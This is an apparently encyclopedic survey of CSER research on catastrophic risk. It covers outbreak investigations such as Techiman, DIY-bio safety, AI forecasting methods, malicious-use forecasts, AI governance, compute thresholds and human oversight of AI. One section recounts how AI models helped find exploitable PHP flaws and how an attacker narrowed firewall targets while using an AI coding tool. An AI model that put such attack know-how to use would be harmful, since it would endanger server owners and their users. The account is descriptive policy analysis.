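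In 2019 the game's designers made AI advance faster than they themselves expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously. By 2024 they found that this pace had been surprisingly accurate. Their choice of companies was less accurate, because the playable firms were all large and established, while in reality young companies such as OpenAI produced many of the leading systems. This could affect the results, since a start-up that needs to impress investors may have more reason to hurry than a firm with large profits from other products.

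### Early warning signs of AI progress

Experts disagree widely about when AI will reach particular levels of ability, and a survey of their predicted dates does not explain why. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone, then at CSER, propose identifying advances that would make many others possible, so that governments can watch for them. They named these warning signs after the canaries that miners used to detect poisonous air.

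Researchers first choose an event to prepare for, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then interview experts about the obstacles to it. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines still lack. They advise against asking machine learning researchers to list the steps towards such a distant goal, because that is not what those researchers know best. Overcoming each limit becomes a milestone for AI.

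Next, the experts draw a causal map, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. They can draw separate maps and combine them, or build one together. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks on the way to an important advance.

Suppose a panel draws arrows from "remembers a long conversation" to "tutors a student for a year", "manages a project" and "runs a series of experiments". It draws a single arrow from "recognises a singer's voice" to "sorts a music collection". Memory would be the better warning sign, because progress there could lead to several large changes at once. If the panel also thought that no system could manage a project without such memory, memory would be a bottleneck too.

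The method is meant to give the public time to influence a technology before companies deploy it. For instance, if better software for detecting emotion in text would soon allow more persuasive political bots, regulators could monitor that research, and a citizens' jury could discuss what to allow. An earlier paper on the method, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), includes results from an initial trial. For the 2021 paper's two worked examples, its authors used only their own suggestions, because they thought the method's value lay in deliberation by a group of experts.

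One possible sign they mention is the ability to summarise text, an example of AI becoming useful for paid work. AI clearly had this ability by 2026. Chatbots summarise reports, meetings and legal documents for a very large number of people, and AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone who treated good summaries as a sign of wider economic effects would have been right.

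However, the sign left little time to prepare, because the language models that could summarise a document could also translate it, answer questions about it and write code. Cremer and Whittlestone expected AI to reach milestones one after another, based on the history of engineering and human development. A map of separate milestones works best in that case. If one method produces many abilities together, the warning comes at almost the same time as the abilities themselves.

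Another of their examples, learning efficiently from small amounts of data, shows a different problem with causal maps, which record what experts believe about a technology that does not yet exist. The experts may not think of every route to it. Large models still train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they can now do much skilled work. A panel in 2021 that had marked data efficiency as a bottleneck for such work would have watched for the wrong development, because companies got round the problem with more data and computing power.

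Cremer and Whittlestone recommend mixing computer scientists with philosophers, developmental psychologists and specialists in animal minds. A broad panel is more likely to notice a missing ability, but it can also bring in misleading comparisons. Children learn to pick up toys years before they can write an essay, whereas AI could write passable essays while robots still struggled with housework. A panel that expected AI to develop in the same order as children would have watched for the wrong warning signs.

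## Field studies and case studies of biological risk

The bioengineering scans and the 80 questions drew on what experts already knew or believed. Other CSER researchers have studied how people deal with biological risk in amateur laboratories, in hospitals facing an unknown disease, and in places damaged by war or disaster.

### Safety in community laboratories

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biology is done outside universities, research institutes and companies, at home or in shared community laboratories. Policymakers and journalists have worried about safety lapses in this "garage biology". Lalitha Sundaram's *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021) examines how such laboratories fit into existing regulation and how they manage safety themselves. She found that people debating how to regulate them tend to ignore how much oversight these laboratories already have.

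The term itself is part of the trouble, because people use it for citizen science, for "grinders" who modify their own bodies, and sometimes for all synthetic biology. A rule written for one group could easily miss another. Sundaram urges policymakers to start from an accurate picture of what happens in these laboratories, and to question the assumptions that an unregulated activity must be unsafe and that official oversight always makes people more careful.

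Most community laboratories limit their members to Biosafety Level 1, which covers experiments with no significant risk to health or the environment, according to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*. At least one, in Berkeley, allows Level 2, where the hazards can be moderate. BioCurious, a laboratory in Silicon Valley, requires members to clear every project with a safety group and forbids them to inject anyone or take human samples. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that everyone who works at the bench there, including trained biologists, must take safety training, and that the safety committee can change or reject an experiment.

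Written rules show that a laboratory has thought about safety, but a researcher has to watch people work to learn whether they follow the rules. Even then, the laboratories that welcome a visitor may be the more careful ones, and someone who wanted to cause harm could avoid them all. Strict regulation also carries a risk, because if a law closed the community laboratories, some hobbyists might carry on at home, where no committee would see their plans.

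### The Techiman outbreak

Freya Jephcott, a field epidemiologist and medical anthropologist, studied how investigators deal with outbreaks of unknown disease. Her most detailed case is from Ghana. She began following it informally as a graduate student, made it a formal study in 2014, and published the results while at CSER. *Ineffective responses to unlikely outbreaks* (Jephcott, Wood and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the investigation from emails, laboratory notebooks, draft papers and interviews.

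Between 21 November and 17 December 2010, a mission hospital in the city of Techiman admitted 16 children with seizures, paralysis and similar symptoms. A German paediatrician there suspected viral encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. The first district health officer to visit thought the children had meningitis or malaria instead. A second officer, who knew the hospital's public health nurse, accepted her view and sent samples to a virologist he knew in Accra, the capital.

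Four samples tested positive for B virus, which macaque monkeys carry in East Asia. Nobody had described it in Africa, which has no wild macaques south of the Sahara. Visiting Japanese researchers had left the experimental test behind some years earlier, and it may have deteriorated.

A team of trainee epidemiologists then spent six days investigating and interviewed three of the 16 families. One father remembered seeing a monkey on his farm many years before. The team also saw some trees at the edge of a village. In its presentation to officials in Accra, the team described these trees as a "forest belt" full of monkeys that connected all the affected communities. However, most of the patients in the largest group came from the city itself, which is largely barren.

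A visiting Dutch medical student had already pointed out in January 2011 that a false positive was more likely than an outbreak of B virus. If, hypothetically, B virus caused one in 10,000 such outbreaks, and the test always detected it but also gave a positive result in 1% of the others, about 99% of positive results would be false. Four positive results would add little evidence if the same faulty test kit produced them all.

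An American army laboratory took six months to reply that the samples it received were too small to test. Another American laboratory reportedly found a baboon virus, but nobody kept a record of the result, and that virus is not known to infect people. By March 2013, after about 42 suspected cases, the investigation had stopped without producing an explanation or any useful public health measures.

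Jephcott and colleagues argue that the monkey theory survived because of who joined the investigation. The virologist tested only for viruses that cause encephalitis because he had heard that the children had it. The trainees heard about a monkey virus, so they looked for monkeys. American researchers joined because they studied new diseases from animals. British visitors suggested that a poison fitted the symptoms better, since many of the children had no fever and had seemed well until the seizures began. An American researcher agreed, but their joint research proposals still covered only infections. Ghana had many specialists in animal-borne disease and few in toxicology.

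Doubts also disappeared as people passed the story on. The paediatrician summarised the typical symptoms and left out the variation between patients, and the trainees heard that the outbreak was "laboratory confirmed". The local officer knew the area best but could not get fuel for his motorbike or paper for questionnaires, while the American researcher was proposing a project that would cost about $100,000.

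A panel of experts would probably have missed much of this. One of the 80 questions is about how to detect unusual outbreaks sooner, and a virologist might well answer that hospitals need better tests. Few specialists would think of motorbike fuel, or suspect that their own expertise could help a bad theory persist. The scientific literature would not have helped them either, because a published review of the training programme described the episode as a successful investigation of Ghana's first B virus outbreak.

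The study describes what happened better than it explains why. Nobody tested the children for poisons, so the cause is still unknown, and Jephcott and colleagues accept that a monkey virus remains possible, though extremely unlikely. Some co-authors took part in the response, which gave the study access to private records but also gave them a stake in the account. It is also hard to separate the effect of the outside experts from the effect of having so little money, because there is no similar outbreak under local leadership for comparison.

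### Ten unexplained outbreaks

Jephcott had also gathered cases for the World Health Organization (WHO). *Investigating outbreaks of initially unknown aetiology in complex settings* (Perrocheau, Jephcott and colleagues, 2023) compared ten outbreaks in Africa and Asia. Investigators found the cause of seven, three of which were poisonings. Many of the investigations started in the wrong direction.

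| Outbreak | Early mistake | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Angola, 2007 | Investigators considered bromide but ruled it out because the symptoms did not match earlier descriptions. | Sodium bromide in table salt |
| Nigeria, 2010 | They suspected meningitis. | Lead from informal gold mining |
| Democratic Republic of Congo, 2014 | They suspected meningitis. | Fake diazepam tablets that contained haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug |
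| Ethiopia, 2017 | They tested first for yellow fever, Ebola and dengue. | Hepatitis A |
| Liberia, 2017 | They suspected food poisoning. | Meningococcal bacteria |

In Nigeria, investigators suspected meningitis, so they included fever in their case definition, the list of signs used to decide who counts as a patient. But many of the poisoned children had no fever. In Liberia, investigators ran a case–control study, which compares people who fell ill with people who did not. The study linked the illness to particular foods, probably because the infection had spread among people who shared a meal.

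Laboratory results could also mislead, because tests in all ten outbreaks found other agents that can cause disease, as one would expect where many people carry malaria. Perrocheau and colleagues recommend describing the first patients precisely before writing a case definition, asking local people about their habits and surroundings, and publishing even failed investigations.

Their cases also qualify the lesson of Techiman by showing that outside experts can be very useful when they advise an investigation. In seven of the ten outbreaks, investigators consulted doctors or toxicologists abroad, often by sending photographs or videos of patients, and in five this helped them identify the disease or the type of illness. In Techiman, the outside experts came mostly from one field and took over from the local officers.

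Perrocheau and colleagues chose outbreaks partly because the investigators were available to talk, and some of them were recalling events from about ten years earlier. They found no activity that reliably led to a quick answer.

*Practical norms in emerging infectious disease control* (Jephcott, Bonney and Arhin-Sam, 2025), a later work on Techiman, argues that unofficial practices often help a health system to function. The samples reached Accra, for instance, because the second officer knew the right people. Reformers who insisted on the official procedure might remove the practices that worked.

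By June 2026 Jephcott was at Cambridge's Centre for Pandemic Risk Management. She told Madad (2026), in *What “Mystery Outbreaks” Teach Us About Public Health*, that most outbreaks of unknown cause turn out to be familiar diseases that look unusual or that the first tests missed. She wants more money for clean water, clinics and local disease officers, because a new disease would be easier to notice if there were less malaria and dysentery. Better tests also matter. Madad notes that early tests in the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had trouble detecting the Bundibugyo virus, partly because they were better suited to other species of Ebola.

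### Epidemics in fragile places

Charlotte Hammer studies why outbreaks start and grow where states are weak or disaster has struck. Before joining CSER, she co-wrote *Risk factors and risk factor cascades for communicable disease outbreaks* (Hammer, Brainard and Hunter, 2018), which reviewed 26 articles on emergencies in which conflict had broken down a state's authority. The paper sorted the risk factors into 12 groups and found that they often triggered one another. Fighting drives people into a camp, for example, where crowding and badly placed latrines spread diarrhoea. The fighting also keeps aid workers away, so nobody treats the sick or reports the outbreak.

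Mass displacement triggered most of the other risk factors, and few factors were specific to one disease. That supports Jephcott's case for basic public health, since clean water protects a camp against several infections at once. But most of the articles listed risk factors without much evidence and did not study how they interact. Hammer and colleagues assembled the cascades themselves and cannot say how often each one happens.

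Hammer founded the IDEA Lab at CSER in January 2025. The lab says its researchers combine field epidemiology with many kinds of data to look for early signs of an epidemic. One of her concerns is the Arctic, where thawing ground exposes reindeer that died of anthrax while mining and new shipping routes bring in more people, she explains in the University of Cambridge's *What’s causing so many disease outbreaks* (2026). A visitor might fall ill after flying home to New York, where a doctor would be unlikely to suspect anthrax in time. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, but another pathogen carried the same way might.

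She also worries about Ukraine, where wounds become infected and drugs run short. Resistant bacteria could develop there and travel with patients who go to other European countries for treatment.

In 2026 Hammer won a grant from the Academy of Medical Sciences to look for tipping points, moments when early action could stop a local outbreak from growing. Health agencies cannot watch everywhere, so she wants to show them where to look. She will need to study both places where an epidemic broke out and places that had the same problems but no epidemic. Otherwise a sign that seems to predict epidemics might just be common wherever people are poor or at war.

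### Dual-use research and the Biological Weapons Convention

Dual-use research is research that can help or harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that advances in biotechnology will help cure diseases but might also lead to the accidental release of a modified flu virus, or to more powerful weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but allows work on the same pathogens for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, and it has no inspectors to check a laboratory's purpose.

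CSER had contributed to discussions on the convention by 2022, according to Maas, and a team led by Luke Kemp had carried out a horizon scan on dual-use concerns for the WHO. These contributions could inform governments, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal even when the evidence for it is strong.

As CSER's executive director, Catherine Rhodes led its partnership with BioRISC, the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College. Biosecurity covers more than weapons, as the range of the 80 questions showed, and government departments other than defence are responsible for much of it.

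Without inspectors, biological risk depends heavily on scientists' own habits. Clare Bryant, a Cambridge immunologist, told the University of Cambridge in 2025 that scientists are "largely responsible for policing our own work" and that AI and new genetic techniques make this harder. University researchers therefore rely on self-regulation too, which weakens the case for treating it as a problem specific to amateurs.

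### AI and engineered pandemics

Much of Cambridge's recent work on biological risk takes place outside CSER. In February 2025 the university launched the Engineered Pandemics Risk Management Programme with a £5.25 million donation to CRASSH, CSER's original host. Its researchers study how AI and gene editing might make it easier to engineer a dangerous pathogen, and who might want to do so. Rob Doubleday, who directs the university's Centre for Science and Policy, said that very little research has examined which groups might want biological weapons, although people commonly assume that many do and lack only the skill.

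By June 2025 Sundaram was working at CRASSH too. She was reviewing more than 50 pandemic exercises, in which officials practise their response to an imaginary outbreak. At a conference reported in Alshallal's *Navigating future pandemics* (2025), she said early results suggested that the scenarios tend to copy recent crises. She called for more imaginative scenarios and better evaluation of what the exercises achieve.

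AI can also help governments to prepare. At the same conference, Bryant recommended using it for prediction, and Laurie Thraves of the Cabinet Office described Britain's Biothreats Radar, software that processes written reports and monitors hospital admissions and transport networks. It could spot a pattern that no single official would see. But such software may miss doubts that the reports leave out. In the Techiman case, a program reading the reports from Accra would have found a "laboratory confirmed" outbreak and no mention of the doubts.

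The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial of 153 novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found that AI models from mid-2025 gave participants no significant advantage on a core set of laboratory tasks. This fits what researchers have seen in community laboratories, where amateurs struggle even with simple experiments because so much of the skill comes from practice.

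A trial can find "no significant advantage" even when AI provides a real one. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20% in a trial with two groups of 76 people, a standard statistical test would miss the difference more than half the time. This trial also did not cover trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from advice. And the models of December 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so governments need new trials before they can rely on the result.

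The trial also does not cover every route to an engineered pandemic. The Cambridge programme considers the deliberate release of a natural pathogen more likely than the release of an artificial one. If so, controls on access to dangerous samples may matter as much as controls on AI.

### From local outbreaks to global catastrophe

Jehn and colleagues describe a global biological catastrophe as one that spreads disease across continents and could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. The Techiman outbreak had about 42 suspected cases. Studying it can show how investigators lose time, but a worldwide pandemic would also test vaccine factories, borders and food supplies.

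None of the ten outbreaks that Perrocheau and colleagues reviewed became a pandemic. Like the years since 1945 without a nuclear war, this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the ten were a random sample, the chance of an outbreak becoming a pandemic could be as high as about 26% by the same 5% threshold. Researchers would need about 30,000 outbreaks in a row without a pandemic to show that the chance was below one in 10,000. The ten were also not a random sample, because the review included only outbreaks whose cause was unclear at first and whose investigators were willing to talk.

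Perrocheau and colleagues recommend that the WHO keep an open record of every reported outbreak and how it ended. Researchers could use it to begin to estimate how often small natural outbreaks grow into large ones. They would still have very few cases of deliberate release from which to estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic.

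## Legal, policy and technical analysis of AI risk

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

Concern about AI brought CSER's founders together, but the centre had no researchers of its own until September 2015. Its first large contribution to the subject was helping with a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, where people who built AI systems met economists, lawyers and philosophers. The organisers kept journalists out and promised to share nobody's remarks without permission, so that guests from rival companies could talk openly. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) included sessions on jobs, the law, and how and when anyone might build human-level AI. Tallinn, Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI would improve very quickly as machines designed better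 machines.

Accounts of who organised the meeting differ. CRASSH, CSER's host at the time, credited the Future of Life Institute and CSER jointly and said that Tallinn had paid for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) named the institute as the only organiser in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a nearly identical article for the institute's website. CSER now says that it "helped organise" the conference, which is probably the fairest description, since the conference page thanks CSER for support but lists none of its staff as organisers.

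An open letter followed on 11 January. Its signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and attached a list of priorities in law, economics and computer science. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) gives the text and reports that more than 70 researchers had signed, including CSER's three founders, four of its advisers and all three founders of DeepMind. Thousands more signed later.

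The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, so someone who thought the founders' fears were exaggerated could still sign it. It is good evidence that leading AI researchers accepted safety as a proper subject by 2015, but weak evidence that they shared CSER's view of how bad things could get. CRASSH's article about the letter reassured readers that human-level AI was "decades away, or possibly even centuries". Progress since then has made a wait of centuries look very unlikely.

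The Future of Life Institute held a second conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and CSER's founders all spoke or sat on panels there. According to CSER, the participants agreed 23 principles for beneficial AI, which more than 1,500 people later signed.

### Forecasts of misuse

By then CSER had staff who could do research on AI. In February 2017 some of them attended a workshop in Oxford on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use the technology. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the results a year later. Seven of its 26 authors worked at Oxford's FHI and four at CSER (Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield, Simon Beard and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh). Three came from OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

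The authors considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents, unemployment and races between developers, and divided deliberate attacks into three domains:

- Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, such as automated hacking or emails written to deceive one particular person.
- Physical security covers attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with swarms of drones or by making self-driving cars crash.
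- Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings that help a government to control its citizens or make honest public debate harder.

Much of the analysis is based on an economic trade-off in which an attacker usually has to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well. Suppose a fraudster can write 20 personal emails a day and one in ten works. That fraudster deceives two people, while sending 100,000 identical emails with a success rate of one in 10,000 deceives ten. If software can write 100,000 personal emails and even one in 100 works, it deceives 1,000. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off for many kinds of attack, and expected attacks to become more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

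They mainly recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that AI researchers consider misuse when choosing what to study. They also asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some results. One option was "central access", in which customers use an AI system through its provider without receiving a copy. Companies now offer many of their strongest models this way, though others release models that anyone can download.

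### The PHP flaws of October 2026

One of the 2018 forecasts was that software would learn from past flaws in code to find new ones faster, and then write programs to exploit them. Brundage and colleagues illustrated this with an invented story in which large companies are the first to use the method, to protect themselves. A year or two later, a criminal gang uses it to infect hundreds of millions of older phones and household devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to recover theirs.

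Events in October 2026 resembled the first part of the story. Constantin (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif had found a critical flaw that August in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Calif had help from an OpenAI model and found the flaw during an audit that OpenAI had paid for. Google's security company Wiz later independently found the same flaw and a second one, using models from Google and OpenAI. Either flaw let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

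*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. This suggests that AI helped turn a neglected weakness into a working attack, which is a large part of what was predicted in 2018. Calif's researchers were more cautious about the model's role. They had used only generally available models and thought their own knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more.

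PHP's developers gave the fix to the largest web hosts before releasing it publicly on 21 October. The mass attacks many people feared did not follow. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October. Another firm, Dream, described a separate campaign against firewalls. The attacker began with about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them to 240 in four countries, broke into 24 and then concentrated on two belonging to an organisation linked to the American government.

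This is the precise targeting that Brundage and colleagues expected. The case also shows why attacks are difficult to trace. Dream blamed a Chinese group because the attacker used the Chinese language, Chinese hacking tools and Chinese AI models, but someone else could use all of these. Dream also found that the attacker had installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A provider that controls access to its model can prevent misuse only if it notices the misuse, and an attacker can switch to a model that runs on private computers.

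The forecast was right about the direction of events, but it was a safe one. It included no probability or date, and products that predicted flaws in code were already on sale. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, an American military research agency, programs had attacked one another's systems automatically, though the winner did badly against human experts. A forecast in 2018 that correctly predicted when AI would start to find serious flaws that experts had missed would deserve more credit.

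Brundage and colleagues expected defenders to succeed where the solution was visible, suited existing incentives and needed little new coordination. They worried more about small organisations and individuals. Large web hosts had staff ready to install the PHP fix, while many smaller sites remained open to attack, and owners of old devices may never receive a fix. Defenders with few staff also have to keep up with every new security release, such as the one on 19 November, when PHP's developers repaired seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete repair in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

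### Checking what developers claim

An AI company can say that its model is safe, but outsiders often cannot see the evidence. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways for outsiders to check such claims. By then Brundage was at OpenAI. Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh took part from Cambridge, along with more than 50 co-authors from other organisations, so most of the work was not CSER's.

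The paper proposed ten mechanisms. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and charities that took part, said they concern institutions, software and hardware. The institutional ones are outside audits, rewards for finding faults, shared records of incidents, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI noted that developers need such evidence too, because they may want to know whether competitors are cutting corners on safety.

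In an audit, an independent organisation tests a specific claim, using access that the public does not have. Suppose a company says its chatbot refuses to help people make a poison. The auditor agrees with the company on what counts as help, signs an agreement to protect trade secrets, and then tries 1,000 different requests. If the chatbot refuses every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests. If people made a million such requests, the chatbot could still give up to about 3,000 harmful answers. Criminals may also think of requests unlike any the auditor tried.

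Auditor independence is also a problem, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) left open who should pay, and recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

A bounty is a payment to anyone who finds a fault and reports it privately. Software companies already paid bounties for security flaws, and "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" suggested trying them for bias and safety problems in AI. A company pays only for results and can attract people with skills it lacks. But if a researcher has a 5% chance of earning £10,000 and the search takes 40 hours, the expected pay is £12.50 an hour. Few experts would work for that, and a criminal might pay more for the same flaw. An unclaimed bounty also doesn't prove that a system is safe, because it may be that nobody competent looked for faults.

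Bounties can also leave software maintainers with more reports than they can handle. The PHP Foundation told Reuters it was receiving more reports while its number of contributors stayed about the same. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme behind the PHP audit, pays for engineers to check each finding before it reaches the maintainers and to help write the repair. The programme examines ordinary software, but AI companies could use the same arrangement for faults in their models.

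Even a perfect check would show only that a claim is true. A company could truthfully say it had tested its model for racial bias without mentioning that it had tested for nothing else. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* accepts that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that laws and their enforcement matter greatly.

### One international body or many

Luke Kemp and Matthijs Maas of CSER, with Peter Cihon of the software company GitHub, asked whether a single international organisation should govern AI or whether states should rely on many overlapping ones. They drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements and identified six trade-offs. Maas describes the work as part of AI:FAR's interest in which institutions could still govern much more powerful systems.

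| Issue | Case for one central body | Case for many bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | It has more authority over states and companies. | Nobody can capture the whole system. |
| Efficiency and participation | States attend one set of meetings, which helps poorer countries to take part. | States can join only the bodies that matter to them. |
| Speed and durability | A settled body can act with confidence in its own field. | New bodies can form quickly, and the failure of one leaves the others standing. |
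| Breadth and depth | One set of rules applies to all members. | A small group can agree on strict rules that a large one would reject. |
| Forum shopping (taking an issue to whichever body is most favourable) | States have nowhere else to go. | States can get round a body that is blocked. |
| Coordination | One secretariat can prevent contradictory rules. | Bodies may learn to divide the work among themselves. |

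The conflict between breadth and depth is probably the hardest of these to avoid. A treaty that requires inspections of AI laboratories might attract 15 states, while one that requires only annual reports might attract 150. The strict treaty is better if the 15 include every country with advanced laboratories, but if one of those countries stays out, companies might move their riskiest work there.

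Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether one exists, and that a badly designed one could be worse than none. They expected governance to remain fragmented for some time, and it has. Governments have since held a series of AI summits, set up national safety institutes and opened a Council of Europe treaty for signature, but none of these has authority over the others.

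The history of earlier treaties is useful but may mislead. Negotiators can spend a decade on a trade agreement because the goods change slowly, but AI models can change greatly between two annual meetings. Slowness may therefore be a more serious fault in an AI regulator than in the organisations studied.

### The rhetoric of a race

States will not join an institution that slows them down if they think a rival is racing ahead. In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave of CFI described three dangers in talk of an AI race. The talk can do harm even if no race follows, because it makes caution look like giving up. It could also lead to a real race, in which developers could neglect safety and the winner might gain dangerous power over everyone else.

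Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then directing AI:FAR from CFI, returned to the subject in 2025. He argued that the evidence for a Chinese national drive towards superintelligence was weak, and that American companies and officials who spoke of a race with China to build it could help start one.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose each of two states gets 3 points if both are cautious and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will be cautious with probability *q* expects 3*q* points from caution and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, from racing, so caution is better if *q* is above one half. A speech that lowers *q* from 60% to 40% would make racing the better choice, even if the rival had never planned to race.

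The result depends on the payoffs. If racing while the rival did not were worth 4 points, because the winner could dominate the other side, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and less alarming language would not help. The argument also concerns governments' intentions, but companies in both countries compete to build better models, which could make them careless even if neither government wants a race.

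Maas also mentions work by AI:FAR researchers and Chinese colleagues on barriers to cooperation in AI ethics. These contacts can give each side better evidence about the other's plans, though academics cannot commit their governments to anything.

### Competition law and cooperation between laboratories

AI companies that wanted to avoid a race might agree to slow down together, but competition law could stop them. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". A joint pause by the leading companies would fit that description closely.

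Maas, who counts the work as AI:FAR's, reports that Belfield and the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua examined 14 proposed forms of cooperation and suggested how companies could arrange them lawfully. One was the "assist clause" in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Keeping the promise might make the last stage of development less hurried, but it would also remove a competitor and could leave one company with enormous power.

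The treaty allows a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than is necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies that shared details of a dangerous fault in their models would probably satisfy all four conditions. If they also exchanged release dates and prices, they would struggle to show that this was necessary for safety. A joint pause is harder to judge because the benefit to consumers would be avoiding a disaster, and the companies would have to convince a regulator that the disaster had been likely.

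The analysis can help lawyers design an agreement, but it cannot show that companies would want one. In *Intelligence Rising*, players faced no competition authority, yet they seldom agreed to slow down and often secretly broke the agreements they made. A government could remove the legal problem by ordering a pause itself, since companies that obey a law are not forming a cartel, but it would need a way to check that they complied.

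### Computing power

One way to check is to monitor the hardware. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked when governments could usefully monitor the chips, data and skilled people that AI needs, and whether special chips could prevent copying or keep a record of their use. Avin and Belfield took this further in 2024 with a large group of co-authors, many of them from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or software because large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be withheld from buyers, their performance can be measured, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

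The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed a systemic risk if its training had taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second would need almost 800 years to do that many, while a data centre with 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days. Few organisations have that many chips, so a regulator could hope to identify them.

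The threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. If developers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, after three years they can train an equally capable model with an eighth as much, far below the original limit. Regulators can lower the threshold, but they then have to monitor many more organisations. Limits on training also do little to control models already on sale. Calif, for example, did not need its own data centre to find the PHP flaw.

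Controlling access to chips also raises a political objection, because it gives a government power over research, business and foreign rivals, which it may use for purposes unrelated to safety. Export controls can slow a rival's work, but they may also convince the rival that a race has begun.

### Measuring generality, capability and control

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. John Burden, who joined CSER in 2020, and José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, wanted to measure more directly the properties that make a system dangerous. They proposed treating three of these properties as matters of degree. Capability is how difficult a task the system can do. Generality is how evenly its ability covers different kinds of task. Control is how much the system can affect its surroundings and itself.

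To separate the first two, researchers give a system many tasks at each level of difficulty *h* and record the share it completes, ψ(*h*). Capability is the area under the resulting curve:

*C* = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

They can then calculate how widely the system's successes and failures are spread:

*S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − *C*<sup>2</sup>)

A small spread means high generality. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, a system that completes every task up to level 5 and none above it has a capability of 5 and a spread of 0. A system that completes half of the tasks at every level, perhaps because it solves all the chess problems and nothing else, also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5. The two would have the same average score, but a safety tester would treat them very differently, because the general system could attempt any moderately hard task, including ones the tester had not thought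 of.

Control matters even when the other two measures are equal. A model that finds a flaw in PHP and describes it to an engineer has little control. The same model with an internet connection and permission to run programs could exploit the flaw.

Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh tested some of these ideas in SafeLife, a simple grid world in which a program earns points for a task and may damage other patterns on the grid while doing it. Whether more capable programs did more or less damage depended partly on how large and complicated the world was relative to their ability. This is a reason not to assume that a more capable system will be safer, but the programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, so the size of the effects may not carry over.

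The measures also need a common scale of difficulty. Researchers can rank chess problems by how many people solve them, but a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a machine. A badly chosen scale may make a system look less general than it is.

Jess Whittlestone, formerly of CSER, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2021 that governments continuously monitor AI's abilities and uses, so that officials would not have to rely on what companies chose to publish.

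### Human oversight

Many laws and company policies require a person to be "in the loop" so that someone can stop an AI system that goes wrong. In 2025 the mathematician Maurice Chiodo of CSER, with Burden and colleagues elsewhere, used ideas from the theory of computation to show that this phrase covers very different arrangements.

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches a system that does all its work without their input. In another, the system produces one recommendation, which the person accepts or rejects. In the most involved, the system repeatedly requests the person's input and uses each answer in its next step. Mathematicians would compare these with a program that runs by itself, one that makes a single outside query and returns the answer as its result, and one that can make queries at any point.

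Chiodo and colleagues argued that assigning legal responsibility trades off against understanding what the AI did. If an official signs off on a single AI recommendation, a court can easily identify who made the decision, but the official may have little idea how the system reached its recommendation. Consulting the system frequently can give the official a better understanding, but it also mixes human and machine decisions until it is hard to say who caused a mistake.

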